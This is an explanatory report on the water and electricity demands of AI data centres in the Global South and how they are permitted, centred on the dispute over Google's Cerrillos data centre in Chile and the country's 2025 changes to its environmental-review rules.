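# Conflicts over water and power for AI data centres in the Global South, and how they are governed

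## What does an AI data centre need, and who has to approve it?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers with its own power supply and cooling. Banks, telephone companies and governments have run them for decades, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Google now rent out computing from very large ones. An AI data centre mainly trains or runs artificial intelligence models, and it uses far more electricity than the older kind. Engineers state the size of a site in megawatts (MW), the most power it can draw at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use, puts a conventional site at 10 to 25 MW and a large AI site at 100 MW or more in *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* (2025). A 100 MW site uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

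AI data centres are getting larger. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) covers 21 AI campuses under construction in the United States, with planned capacities between 600 MW and 5,000 MW. The agency estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025.

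A data centre needs uninterrupted power and a way to remove heat, because almost all the electricity its servers use becomes heat. Many designs use water for cooling. Developers are now planning large sites in Latin America, Asia and Africa, including in places where the electricity network or water supply is already inadequate. Residents have fought a number of these projects through planning offices, courts and street protests.

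### Which countries, and how much of the world's capacity

"Global South" has no official list of members. It usually covers Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, and Asia apart from rich economies such as Japan and South Korea. Income is a poor guide to membership. The World Bank counts Chile and Uruguay as high-income countries, but both are usually included, and both have had disputes over data centres. China is hard to classify because its data centre industry is among the largest in the world and mostly built with domestic money, and many statistics treat it separately.

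Emerging and developing economies other than China have over two-thirds of the world's people but less than 10% of data centre capacity, by the IEA's 2025 count. The Global South's share without China is somewhat higher, because the IEA classes Chile, Colombia and Mexico as advanced economies. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital progress, divides capacity by country income, but covers only co-location sites, whose owners rent space to other companies. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of that capacity, upper-middle-income countries (including China) 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of data centre capacity, according to an industry report that Wolfenden (2026) summarised for TechAfrica News.

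Data centre construction is very uneven across the Global South. Malaysia, India and Brazil are the main destinations for foreign investment, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the World Bank Group's private-investment arm. Mexico is a second Latin American hub, followed by Chile and Colombia. Yearly spending on data centres in emerging and developing economies rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of about $31 billion in 2024, though the later figures include projects that companies have only announced.

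### Training and inference

Training builds a model in one long computation. Inference runs the finished model each time a user makes a request. The same building can do both, but the two load the electricity network differently, and users wait for a response only during inference.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for several days to several months. Meta, for example, trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. From hour to hour, such a run uses power steadily, like a large industrial plant, but its demand can swing sharply within seconds. The chips work in step, and when they all stop to exchange results or save their progress, the power draw can drop towards a floor of 20 to 25% of full power and climb back within seconds. Operators need batteries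 or similar equipment to keep those swings off the public network.

The load from answering users' requests (inference) rises and falls with the day and the week, and an operator cannot postpone a request while somebody waits for the reply. Service is also slower the farther a user is from the data centre, and the World Bank says live speech recognition and the control of robots work better with a site nearby. Training does not need to be near users, which affects whether local limits on water and power can push AI work elsewhere. So far, even the largest sites have mostly been built near cities. Of the 21 American campuses in the IEA's sample, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many of them will need more power than the city itself.

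Inference probably takes the larger part of the electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2022 article by Facebook's AI researchers that splits the company's AI power into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. These figures cover only one company, before chatbots became widely used, and include recommendation systems. The split matters less than it may seem for the network that supplies a site, because the network must be able to meet the site's peak demand either way.

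### From the chip to the outside air

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes cooling as three loops that pass heat from one to the next.

The first loop takes heat out of the racks, the fridge-sized cabinets that hold the servers. Fans can blow cool air through them, or pumps can push liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. AI has forced a move to liquid because air can no longer remove the heat fast enough. According to the IEA, a rack of Nvidia's 2020 chips drew about 13 kilowatts (kW), and a rack of its Blackwell generation draws about 130 kW. Mughees and colleagues put the newer Vera Rubin racks at 190 to 230 kW.

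The second loop carries the heat from the server room to the plant room. In most conventional sites it runs through a chiller, a refrigeration machine that uses a lot of electricity to make cold water. The third loop releases the heat outdoors and accounts for nearly all the water use that people argue about.

The third loop traditionally uses a cooling tower, where warm water falls while fans draw air up past it. Some of the water evaporates and is lost, carrying away heat, and the rest comes out cool and is reused. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some of it and top the tower up. The alternative to this evaporative cooling is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. Fans push outside air over sealed pipes, and nothing evaporates, but the liquid can be cooled only to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. Masanet uses a gap of 5 °C as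 a rule of thumb, so a site whose chips accept coolant at 45 °C can run on dry coolers until the outside air reaches 40 °C. A site that needs coolant at 25 °C has to switch on its chillers on any warm day.

The phrases "air cooling" and "air-cooled" in company statements cause confusion. Planners and residents mostly use "air cooling" for a site that releases its heat to the outside air without evaporating water. Engineers often use "air-cooled" for just the first cooling loop, where air passes over the servers. A building that is air-cooled in the engineers' sense can still have cooling towers on the roof that evaporate water.

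The other term is "closed loop", which means that the same liquid circulates in a sealed circuit. The first loop of a liquid-cooled site is closed, and the second loop is closed at every site, whatever happens outdoors. Some cooling towers are also called "closed-circuit" because the liquid never leaves the pipes, but the operator sprays other water over the pipes, and that water evaporates. Even a truly dry site has to fill its pipes once. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of computers takes between 468,000 and 1.5 million litres, roughly what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. A developer's promise of a closed loop therefore means very little unless it is clear how the outdoor loop works.

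### PUE, WUE and two meanings of "use"

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, for every 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) its computers use, a site uses another 20 kWh for cooling, power conversion and lighting. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site for each kWh the computers use.

Water "use" can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes, or consumption, which is the part it does not return, mostly because it has evaporated. Homes and offices consume much less than they withdraw, because most of their water returns through the sewers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the United States, found that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they take, against about 12% for other customers of public water systems. As a result, little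 of that water reaches the sewage works, and less flows into the river downstream.

Masanet notes that some analysts calculate WUE using total water intake, while others use water consumption. At an evaporation rate of 75%, a site that consumes 1.2 litres per kWh takes in 1.6, so two companies can report different figures for identical buildings.

PUE, a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its servers use, can improve even while the total rises. Chips leak more current when they run hot, so warmer coolant saves energy on cooling but makes the servers draw more electricity. Eventually the extra server power exceeds the cooling savings, but PUE keeps improving because cooling makes up a smaller share of the total.

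### A worked example: 100 MW

If a site's computers draw 100 MW all year, they use 876 million kWh (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). The site's water use can be estimated from this figure.

The best recent figures come from a simulation of liquid-cooled racks in 57 cities across 19 climate zones, in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026). Coolant entered the racks at 20 to 50 °C, and closed-circuit towers of the kind described above released the heat outdoors. WUE ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh, with a median of 1.21, and was highest in hot, dry climates. At these rates, the 100 MW site would use between 334,000 and 2.3 million cubic metres of water a year, with about 1.06 million at the median.

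Much of this depends on how the operator runs the towers. These towers can run dry in cool weather, using only fans, and the operator chooses the outside temperature at which the sprays turn on. Zhang and colleagues tested several settings.

| Sprays come on above | Median WUE (litres per kWh) | Water for the 100 MW site, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.214 | 1.06 million m³ |
| 10 °C | 0.820 | 718,000 m³ |
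| 20 °C | 0.369 | 323,000 m³ |
| 30 °C | 0.026 | 23,000 m³ |
| 40 °C | 0.000 | none |

The same hardware can evaporate a million cubic metres of water or almost none. If a permit names the equipment but doesn't limit water use, the operator decides how much to use.

Cooling a data centre without evaporating water has traditionally taken more electricity. As an illustration, dry cooling might raise PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 in a conventional design. For 100 MW of computing, that adds 20 MW to the site's demand, or about 175 million kWh a year. In the model, this penalty nearly disappears for AI sites with warm coolant. Median PUE was 1.083 with evaporation and 1.075 without, so the same 100 MW of computing would need a total of 108.3 MW with evaporation and 107.5 MW without. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, because dry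 coolers have no spray pumps to run.

Coolant has to be at 49 °C for dry coolers to do all the cooling, without a chiller, for 99.5% of the year in every climate zone, though Abu Dhabi needed 50 °C. At 45 °C, which Nvidia says its Vera Rubin hardware will accept, dry coolers could do this on about 77% of the world's land, and the remaining land is the hottest. The weather data describe a typical year, so they leave out the worst heatwaves, and the PUE figures leave out the extra power that hot chips draw. In Hong Kong, an evaporative system used the least total energy with coolant set at 31 °C.

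Han and colleagues, however, quote an estimate that evaporative cooling at a technology company's new campuses in Louisiana cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35% when the grid is at its summer peak. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, which covers a whole year with warm coolant, because the Louisiana estimate covers the hottest hours at a particular site, where some of the equipment may still need cool air. A company's claim that it must use water to save power, or that it can do without water with no drawback, is therefore hard to assess without knowing the coolant temperature and the local climate.

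### Why the yearly figure misleads

A city can usually supply a data centre with a million cubic metres of water over a year, but its waterworks may not be able to meet the site's demand on a single afternoon in a heatwave.

A site's peak water use depends on how much heat it sheds by evaporation. Evaporating a litre of water carries off roughly 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that sheds 100 MW by evaporation alone, day and night, loses about 3.6 million litres a day, and somewhat more in hot dry air. If its sprays start at 20 °C, the site averages about 890,000 litres a day over the year, and a day that never cools below 20 °C takes four times that. If they start at 30 °C, the average falls to about 62,000 litres a day, but twelve hours above 30 °C take 1.8 million, nearly thirty times as much. The less water a site uses over the year, the higher its peak is relative to its average. A site with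 an accurately reported low WUE can still empty the reservoir tank on the hottest day.

In the United States, Han and colleagues found that a data centre's water use on its peak day is often six times the average and sometimes more than ten times. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak-to-average ratio of 6 to 30 for data centres, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other water users. It also estimates that peak-day evaporation at each of ten American sites would equal between 0.2% and 134% of what the local water utility can deliver.

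A data centre's demand for water or power, depending on how it is cooled, tends to peak in hot weather, when households and farms also need more water, rivers are lower and air conditioners load the electricity network. Storage tanks that fill at night can reduce the peak, as Masanet points out, though few estimates account for either the peak or the tanks. Google's first design for a data centre in Uruguay would have used a projected 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The company changed to air cooling after the worst drought in seven decades and public opposition.

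### Water used to make the electricity

Besides the water it uses directly on site, a data centre uses water indirectly through the power stations that supply its electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water in their cooling systems, and water also evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams. Analysts estimate this indirect use by multiplying the site's electricity use by a factor in litres per kWh.

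Masanet's review reports published water consumption factors for fuel-burning and nuclear plants of between zero and just under 5 litres per kWh. The 100 MW site uses about 949 million kWh at a PUE of 1.083, so its indirect water consumption could be anything up to about 4.7 million cubic metres, several times the median figure for direct use. Generating the extra 175 million kWh that dry cooling requires in a conventional design could evaporate nearly 0.9 million cubic metres at the plants that consume the most water per kWh. That water would come from elsewhere, perhaps from another river basin hundreds of kilometres away, so the direct figure is the relevant one for people worried about their own wells.

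Power stations withdraw far more water than they consume, because many take in river water and return nearly all of it a little warmer. Withdrawals exceed 200 litres per kWh in some cases. This helps explain the gap between the world totals for withdrawal and consumption. Rottenberg and colleagues report IEA estimates for 2023 of around 5,500 billion litres withdrawn because of data centres and about 560 billion consumed.

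Estimates of a data centre's water use vary widely when its power comes from dams. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation whether or not anyone uses the power, and they also serve irrigation and flood control. Masanet gives two consumption factors for American hydropower, both from the same source. Attributing all the evaporation to electricity gives 84 litres per kWh. Counting only the evaporation the dam has added, and dividing it among the reservoir's uses, gives 4.32. For the 100 MW site, the first factor gives about 80 million cubic metres a year and the second about 4 million. In Brazil, which depends heavily on dams, campaigners and companies could therefore cite defensible estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. Masanet found that many of the 31 studies reviewed did not make clear how they treated hydropower.

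### The approvals, in order

A data centre developer needs permission from several offices, usually in the order below, although countries merge steps, skip them or run them side by side. Indonesia, for example, handles approvals through a single online system, which Aykut and colleagues say gives investors a clearer path.

**Land use.** A municipality or planning authority decides whether an industrial building may stand on the plot, and how large, tall and noisy it may be. If the land needs to be rezoned, for example from farmland, the law generally requires public notice, and neighbours can object in writing or at a hearing. If the plot is already zoned for industry, there may be no decision for them to object to.

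During screening, the environmental authority compares the project with a list of types and sizes, and sends projects above a threshold to environmental review. The list may not mention data centres, so the decision can depend on a single part of the site, such as the diesel tanks for the backup generators, the power line or a well. Officials normally rely on the developer's description of the project. The public seldom has a formal say, and opponents may learn of the decision only once it is final, when they can only appeal or sue.

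**Environmental review.** The developer submits a study of the project's expected effects, including water use, noise, generator exhaust and waste. Agencies question the study, and the authority then rejects the project or approves it, often with conditions. This is the public's main chance to take part, since most systems publish the study, set a period for comments and allow an appeal to a court or tribunal. Many also have a shorter review for projects with supposedly minor effects, which gives the public fewer rights. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the permit for Google's Cerrillos project in Santiago. A review normally covers one project at a time. Akinade and colleagues count this among the main gaps in regulation, because five sites can each pass and together take more water than the river or the waterworks can supply.

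A developer who wants to pump water from a well or river needs a right to do so from the water authority. In some countries, others who depend on the same source can oppose the application, and the application can fail if the source is overdrawn, as may happen in Mexico when an aquifer is in deficit. Han and colleagues found that most sites in the United States avoid this step by buying treated water from the public utility. Residents do not normally get to comment on the supply contract, though it can commit a large part of the town's spare capacity. Akinade and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had a water permit specific to data centres as of 2025.

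**Grid connection.** The developer asks the network company for permission to draw a set number of megawatts, and engineers study whether the lines and transformers can carry the load. Mughees and colleagues stress that a region with plenty of power stations may still have little spare capacity at a particular substation, so a national surplus of electricity doesn't guarantee a connection. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) notes that developers often initially request more power than they need and fill the building with servers over several years. This leaves the network company unsure how much to build. It can offer a faster connection to a developer who agrees to cut demand when the network is short of capacity. The developer and the network company settle all this between themselves. The public usually gets a hearing only if a new power line needs its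 own environmental review, or if a regulator holds hearings on electricity prices.

A data centre needs an **operating licence** before it opens. Officials check that the builder has followed the plans and met the conditions of earlier permits. In Brazil, this is the last of three environmental licences, after a preliminary one for the location and design and another for construction. Residents can report a breach at this stage and for as long as the site runs, but it is far harder for officials to refuse a data centre once it has been built.

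## Can environmental review stop a data centre?

In February 2024 a Chilean court suspended the permit for a Google data centre in Cerrillos, on the outskirts of Santiago, because the authorities had not properly assessed its effect on the groundwater. In October 2026 Chile's environmental agency decided that Google could build a data centre on the same land without an environmental review. In the meantime Google had abandoned water cooling, and the government had changed the list of projects that need a review.

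Chile has been trying to attract data centres. The property consultancy Colliers counted 36 in operation and 34 planned, most of them in the outlying municipalities of the capital region, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026). The government of Gabriel Boric, president until March 2026, drew up a National Data Center Plan for 2024 to 2030. The plan projected dozens of new sites and billions of dollars of investment, according to *Data centers en Chile* (Montano, 2026). The science ministry's guide for investors, *¿Cómo instalar un Data Center en Chile?* (MinCiencia, 2025), promotes the country's increasingly clean electricity supply, good network connections and stable political climate.

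Chile's environmental assessment agency, the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (SEA), runs the reviews. A project that would significantly affect water, air or soil needs a full impact study. If the developer can show that it would not, a shorter document called an environmental declaration is enough. A regional commission then approves or rejects the project.

### A permit in seven months

Google took the shorter route by filing a declaration through its Chilean subsidiary, Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna. The SEA accepted it for processing on 19 July 2019, according to the ruling on the case by Santiago's Second Environmental Court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). The US$200 million plan included two server buildings, cooling towers and emergency generators, with a working life of 28 years. Three wells on the site would supply the towers with up to 169 litres of water a second from the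 Santiago Central aquifer, or 14.6 million litres a day if pumped continuously at that rate.

The figure of 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, was a maximum, and normal use would probably have been far lower. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat from a site drawing about 400 MW, and a US$200 million project is very unlikely to be that large. By comparison, a 100 MW site planned for Lampa, north of Santiago, has a declared cost of US$850 million. But Google asked the authorities to judge the project on the maximum flow.

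Local residents learned of the plan in 2019 and formed MOSACAT, the Community Socio-Environmental Movement for Water and Territory. Its members tell its story in an interview with Rüsberg (2026), *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*. When a developer files only a declaration, the public gets a formal comment period only if somebody asks for one in time. The SEA received a request on 19 August 2019, a month after it had accepted the declaration, and rejected the request as too late.

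The Dirección General de Aguas (DGA), the national water authority, had classed the aquifer as a restricted area in 2005. In August 2019 it asked Google to assess how much its pumping would affect this scarce resource. Google modelled the water level over 30 years, including the effect of other wells within about a kilometre. On 31 January 2020 the DGA replied that the model left out the aquifer's direct recharge. It could not rule out that the predicted fall of 60 centimetres would be a significant harm, and said Google had not shown that the project did not need a full study.

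Four days later the SEA asked the DGA to clarify its position, and on 7 February the DGA gave a different answer. Google already held four water rights, which the DGA had allowed it to move to Cerrillos, and was not asking for new ones. Chile charges owners a fee for water rights they leave unused, and the DGA's records showed no such fee on these four since 2007. The DGA inferred that somebody had been pumping this water all along, so the total pumped from the aquifer would stay the same and the project would have no effect.

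This was a weak basis for a finding of no effect, because the absence of a fee does not show how much water was pumped. The DGA partly acknowledged this in the same letter, noting that only field data from before the move could complete the analysis. It also called Google's groundwater information deficient and expected pumping at the new location to lower the water level in neighbours' wells. It asked for monthly monitoring, and for corrective measures if levels fell further than the model predicted.

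The regional commission approved the project on 24 February 2020. According to La Tercera's *Google Chile*, the commission took 50 minutes that day to back three projects worth a total of US$461 million.

### The switch to air cooling

In April 2020 opponents asked the SEA to annul the permit, but it refused in October. The municipality of Cerrillos and a group of residents then went to the Second Environmental Court. Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google data center v. Evaluation Commission* gives water availability and air quality as their main concerns. The court refused to hear the residents because their lawyer's power of attorney was not in order, but the Supreme Court made it reconsider.

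The judges set a hearing for 2 December 2021, and the parties asked for a 90-day pause. In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, which would end the use of the three wells. The timing suggests a negotiated settlement, although none is mentioned in the court's account.

Google submitted this change to the SEA through a *consulta de pertinencia*, a voluntary procedure in which a company describes a project, or a change to one, and asks the SEA to confirm that it does not need an environmental review. The public does not take part. On 7 June 2022 the SEA answered that Google's change needed no review.

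The municipality then withdrew its claim, saying that the data centre would no longer use groundwater. Thirteen residents also withdrew, according to *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026). Only one claimant, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued. Google argued that she no longer had a personal interest in the case, partly because she had moved to another municipality. Her lawyer filed papers to step down, and only the lawyers for the SEA and Google's subsidiary spoke at the hearing.

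### What the court decided

The court nevertheless found for her on 26 February 2024, in case R-271-2020. Google had argued that the dispute over water was moot because the site would not use the wells. The judges replied that the SEA's answer to a consulta does not bind an environmental review. Under the SEA's own instructions, such an answer grants no rights and authorises nothing, and the SEA had written in this one that it did not alter the permit. The 2020 permit still described a data centre with wells, so the court examined it.

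The judges first considered the state of the aquifer, where the DGA had restricted new water rights in 2005 and stopped granting them in November 2019, three months before the commission approved the project. Google argued that these measures apply only to new rights, and that its own were older. But the DGA had written in 2019 that owning a water right does not excuse a developer from assessing the effects of using it. The court found that the DGA's later reliance on the fee records contradicted this position, and that the later letter contained hypotheses rather than the evidence the law required.

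The judges also held that the authorities should have assessed such a vulnerable aquifer in its worst likely condition, including the effects of climate change. The SEA had answered the original complaint by saying that climate change was not part of the rules it applied. The judges accepted that no law or regulation required the authorities to consider it, but they relied on the precautionary principle. More than a decade of drought had already reduced the recharge of aquifers in central Chile, so a model that ignored climate change could be too optimistic. This was the boldest step in the ruling and the one a developer could most fairly complain about, because the test did not exist when Google filed. The government later added climate change to the review regulations.

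The complaint also covered air pollution, archaeology and traffic, but the court found the permit unlawful only on water. It annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest without rejecting the project, and sent the review back to its last round of questions so that Google could add the effects of climate change on the aquifer. The judges told the SEA to consider that the cooling system might change. Google could therefore have returned with its air-cooled design and asked for a supplementary approval.

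Google Chile first said it would keep working with the authorities, La Tercera (2024) reported. In September 2024 it dropped the design approved in 2020 and announced it would start again with an air-cooled one, according to the local paper La Batalla and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google to halt data centre project in Santiago to address environmental concerns* (2024).

MOSACAT's campaign and the legal claims had moved Google away from water cooling two years before the ruling. The ruling, which depended on a single resident who had refused to withdraw, prevented Google from building in the meantime. In June 2026, seven years after the first filing, the data centre was still unbuilt.

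### Why diesel and cables brought data centres into review

The court could examine the water question only because the project had entered review on other grounds. Data centres are not on Chile's screening list, so a developer has to check whether some part of the site fits one of the general items. In January 2026 the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (SEA) published guidance that is meant to describe data centres, their most common impacts and the items that apply to them, according to its official notice, *Tiene presente la observancia del criterio de evaluación en el SEIA* (2026). The law firm JDF, in *Nueva guía SEA*, identifies two main triggers: the storage of flammable substances, chiefly diesel, and high-voltage electrical works.

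Diesel works as a trigger for environmental review because a data centre must keep running when the public grid fails, so it needs enough fuel on site to run its backup generators until tankers can deliver more. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the size of the tanks depends on the site's power demand and the number of hours the operator wants to cover.

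| Power the site draws | Diesel for 24 hours | Diesel for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 48 tonnes | 96 tonnes |
| 50 MW | 240 tonnes | 480 tonnes |
| 100 MW | 480 tonnes | 960 tonnes |
| 200 MW | 960 tonnes | 1,920 tonnes |

Until January 2026, storing 80 tonnes of fuel was enough to require an environmental review. Any site above about 17 MW with a day's fuel met that threshold, as did a 10 MW site with fuel for two days.

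The other trigger for review is the power supply. A 100 MW site supplied at 23 kilovolts (kV), a typical voltage for local distribution lines, would need about 2,500 amps, several times what one such line ordinarily carries. Large sites therefore need a higher-voltage connection, and the old rules required a review for any line above 23 kV, whatever its length. The Cerrillos project entered review in 2019 under this rule because of a planned cable between the Pucará de Chena and Chena substations, and only then could the DGA ask about the wells.

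The old screening also had gaps. The Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2025) describes a data centre that first went ahead with only a building permit because it matched no item on the screening list.

### Supreme Decree 17/2025

Boric signed Supreme Decree 17 on 17 June 2025. The Comptroller General, who checks that decrees are legal, cleared it on 31 December, according to the law firm Guerrero's *Modificacion al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026), and it appeared in the official gazette on 21 January 2026. It made two changes for data centres. Storing flammable substances now triggers environmental review at 1,000 tonnes, up from 80, and a power line triggers it only if it both carries more than 23 kV and is longer than 2 kilometres.

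Under a 1,000-tonne threshold, a site can store enough diesel to run about 200 MW for a day, or about 100 MW for two days, without needing a review. Data Center Chile 2, a US$150 million project by the operator Ascenty, went through review under the old rules. Its file at the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental lists 30 generators and 663 tonnes of diesel, eight times the old threshold and two-thirds of the new one.

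The environment ministry gave general reasons in the preamble, published as Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026). It wrote that the list should predict well which projects are likely to cause environmental impacts, and that the new thresholds reflect changes in other regulations, better technology and experience with past reviews. In a document from the consultation file, Ministerio del Medio Ambiente (2025), it explained that the diesel figure was chosen for consistency with a 2015 health ministry regulation on storing hazardous substances. Strategic Energy's *Chile overhauls environmental impact assessment rules to fast-track projects* (2026) reports the government's wider argument that the SEA should concentrate on projects with significant impacts, under criteria that date in part from the 1990s. Guerrero adds that more and more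 low-impact projects had been entering the system and that lawsuits were increasing.

Opponents say that the government tailored these changes to data centres, but the decree's text gives that charge little support. It never mentions data centres, and its 25 amendments cover drinking-water systems, shellfish farms, mine waste and rubbish dumps, among others. Roa Núñez's report wrongly describes the diesel and power-line thresholds as the only things the decree changed. The decree also raised the storage thresholds for toxic, explosive and corrosive substances. The timing does fit the government's data centre policy, though. The SEA approved its data centre guidance the day before the decree appeared, and the law firm Carey's *SEA publishes new evaluation criterion applicable to data center projects* (2026) describes the guidance as in line with both the national plan and the new rules.

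Whatever the motive, the ministry's reason fits a fuel depot better than a data centre. A health regulation on hazardous storage deals with fires and spills, so it makes sense to review a depot only when its tanks are large enough to be dangerous. At a data centre, the amount of diesel stored had also served, probably by accident, as a measure of the whole site's size and of its noise, heat and demand for water and power. Raising the threshold to suit the tanks also removed the review of those other effects.

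### Google files again

In June 2026 Google proposed an air-cooled data centre for the same plot, also costing US$200 million. This time it filed only a consulta de pertinencia, asking the SEA to confirm that the project needed no review.

On 20 August a group of organisations and a lawyer wrote to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights in the Americas. Roa Núñez lists the signatories as MOSACAT, the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts (OLCA), Acción Cívica, a centre at Anglia Ruskin University in England, a human rights clinic at the University of Virginia's law school, and the environmental lawyer Gonzalo Sánchez Sandoval. They asked the commission to use its power under Article 41 of the American Convention on Human Rights to request information from Chile. That power does not let the commission annul a decree.

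The letter argues that the government raised the only threshold that mattered to data centres, the one for storing flammable substances such as diesel. The government left the threshold for producing or reusing them unchanged, but data centres store fuel and never produce it. This overstates the case a little, because power lines had also brought projects into review, including Cerrillos. The letter also points out that the court had refused in 2024 to accept a consulta in place of a review, and that a consulta was now the only environmental procedure the project had to go through.

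Early in September MOSACAT and OLCA also asked the SEA directly not to exempt the project from review and public participation (El Ciudadano, *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos*, 2026). They argued that the SEA should not treat a project as new when the environmental court had partly annulled its approval. BioBioChile reported on 19 October 2026 that the SEA had decided in Google's favour, as did Godoy (2026) the next day in *Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental autoriza la construcción de un nuevo centro*.

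The campaign then moved to the regional government, where MOSACAT and OLCA spoke to the environment committee of Santiago's regional council in November. According to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026), MOSACAT asked the regional government to pay for an independent study of how the data centre would affect Cerrillos.

### Does air cooling settle the matter?

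Google is largely right about water. It no longer plans to take up to 169 litres a second from the aquifer, which was the only point on which the court faulted the permit. The municipality thought this change was enough to drop its case in 2022. The data centre would still need water to fill its pipes for the first time, and would use water indirectly through power stations.

But Google's promise not to pump is less secure than it would have been after a review. Environmental approvals in Chile carry conditions, and the 2020 permit required Google to monitor the groundwater and act if it fell. The answer to a consulta relies on the company's own description of its project and sets no such conditions. Google held rights to three wells on the site, and pumping from them was not what had originally triggered the project's review. Google may not want to use the wells, but the SEA's decision does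 not by itself forbid it.

The opponents' other objections concern effects that air cooling does not reduce or makes worse. In an ordinary design, it uses more electricity. It also needs many large fans, and a big site needs a lot of machinery. The plans for Lampa include 90 chillers and 45 emergency generators of 2.5 MW each. A dry system also blows heat out as hot air close to the building. Whether the neighbourhood would notice depends on the size of the site, the wind and the distance to the nearest homes, and neither MOSACAT nor OLCA has published a measurement for Cerrillos. MOSACAT has in effect admitted this by requesting a study, which Google would have had to pay for in a review.

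Residents worry about leaks from the diesel tanks, which could reach the same aquifer that Google no longer wants to pump, and about air pollution from the generators, which occurs whenever they run, including during tests. The claim against the 2020 permit had already alleged that the project would exceed the limits in Santiago's air pollution plan. The SEA replied that a project over those limits must offset its emissions, but that this does not make the impact significant in law. A consulta does not exempt a company from that plan, other environmental rules or the need for sector permits, so an air-cooled data centre in Cerrillos must still obey the law on air and noise.

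The procedure that considered the effects together and let outsiders question them is gone. The signatories of the August letter complain that the SEA decides a consulta on the company's papers alone, notifies only the company, and leaves nobody else with standing to challenge the answer. The public had little say in 2019 either, because the SEA refused the request for participation, but the DGA's objections went on file and residents later used them in court. Only a few years before the procedure ended, the government had amended the same regulations to widen participation in line with the Escazú Agreement, a regional treaty on environmental rights. The ministry's best reply is that it can't review everything, and that staff who spend months on harmless declarations have less time for harmful projects. That argument would be stronger if the list of projects that need review had a separate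 item for data centres, with a threshold in megawatts or litres.

Lucio Cuenca, the director of OLCA, told the regional council's committee that the heat from data centres is a problem for the whole metropolitan region. One site's contribution may well be small, but a consulta determines only whether a single project fits an item on the list. Another 34 sites are planned, mostly around Santiago, and nobody has to add up their heat, exhaust and demand for power.

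### Other data centres around Santiago

Environmental review had not kept data centres out of the capital before the decree. Google's first Chilean data centre is in Quilicura, a municipality on the northern edge of the city. The company filed a declaration for it in December 2014. The news outlet Rest of World reported that by 2018 the site was authorised to pump 50 litres a second from wells, or more than a billion litres a year (report available in Wildcats and Black Sheep, *US Tech Giants Building Dozens of Data Centers In Chile*, 2024).

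The municipality also has a wetland, which the residents' group Resistencia Socioambiental Quilicura defends against the data centres. *Data centers as centers of conflict*, an academic study, compares the group with MOSACAT and links the two disputes through their wetlands. The study's decolonial perspective puts it close to the residents' side. Vallejos, an activist who has tracked the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Chile, has filed formal comments since 2022 on Microsoft's new site in the Santiago area, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech giants build dozens of data centers in Chile*. He and others want compensation for environmental damage and want each site's water and energy use to be published. Opponents in Cerrillos challenged a permit before construction began, and Google changed the design, but in Quilicura, where the campaign has had a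 different result, Google's data centre was already pumping water.

Ascenty's Data Hall Quilicura went through an ordinary review in the last year of the old rules. The company filed its declaration in December 2024. The agencies sent their questions in January 2025, the process paused while the company prepared its answers, and the regional commission had to rule on a request for public participation. The Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2025) issued its evaluation report that October, about ten months after the filing.

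A consulta is quicker. The developer Terranova submitted one on 5 May 2026 for a data centre at Alto Jahuel, south of the capital, and the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2026) replied in late July, less than twelve weeks later.

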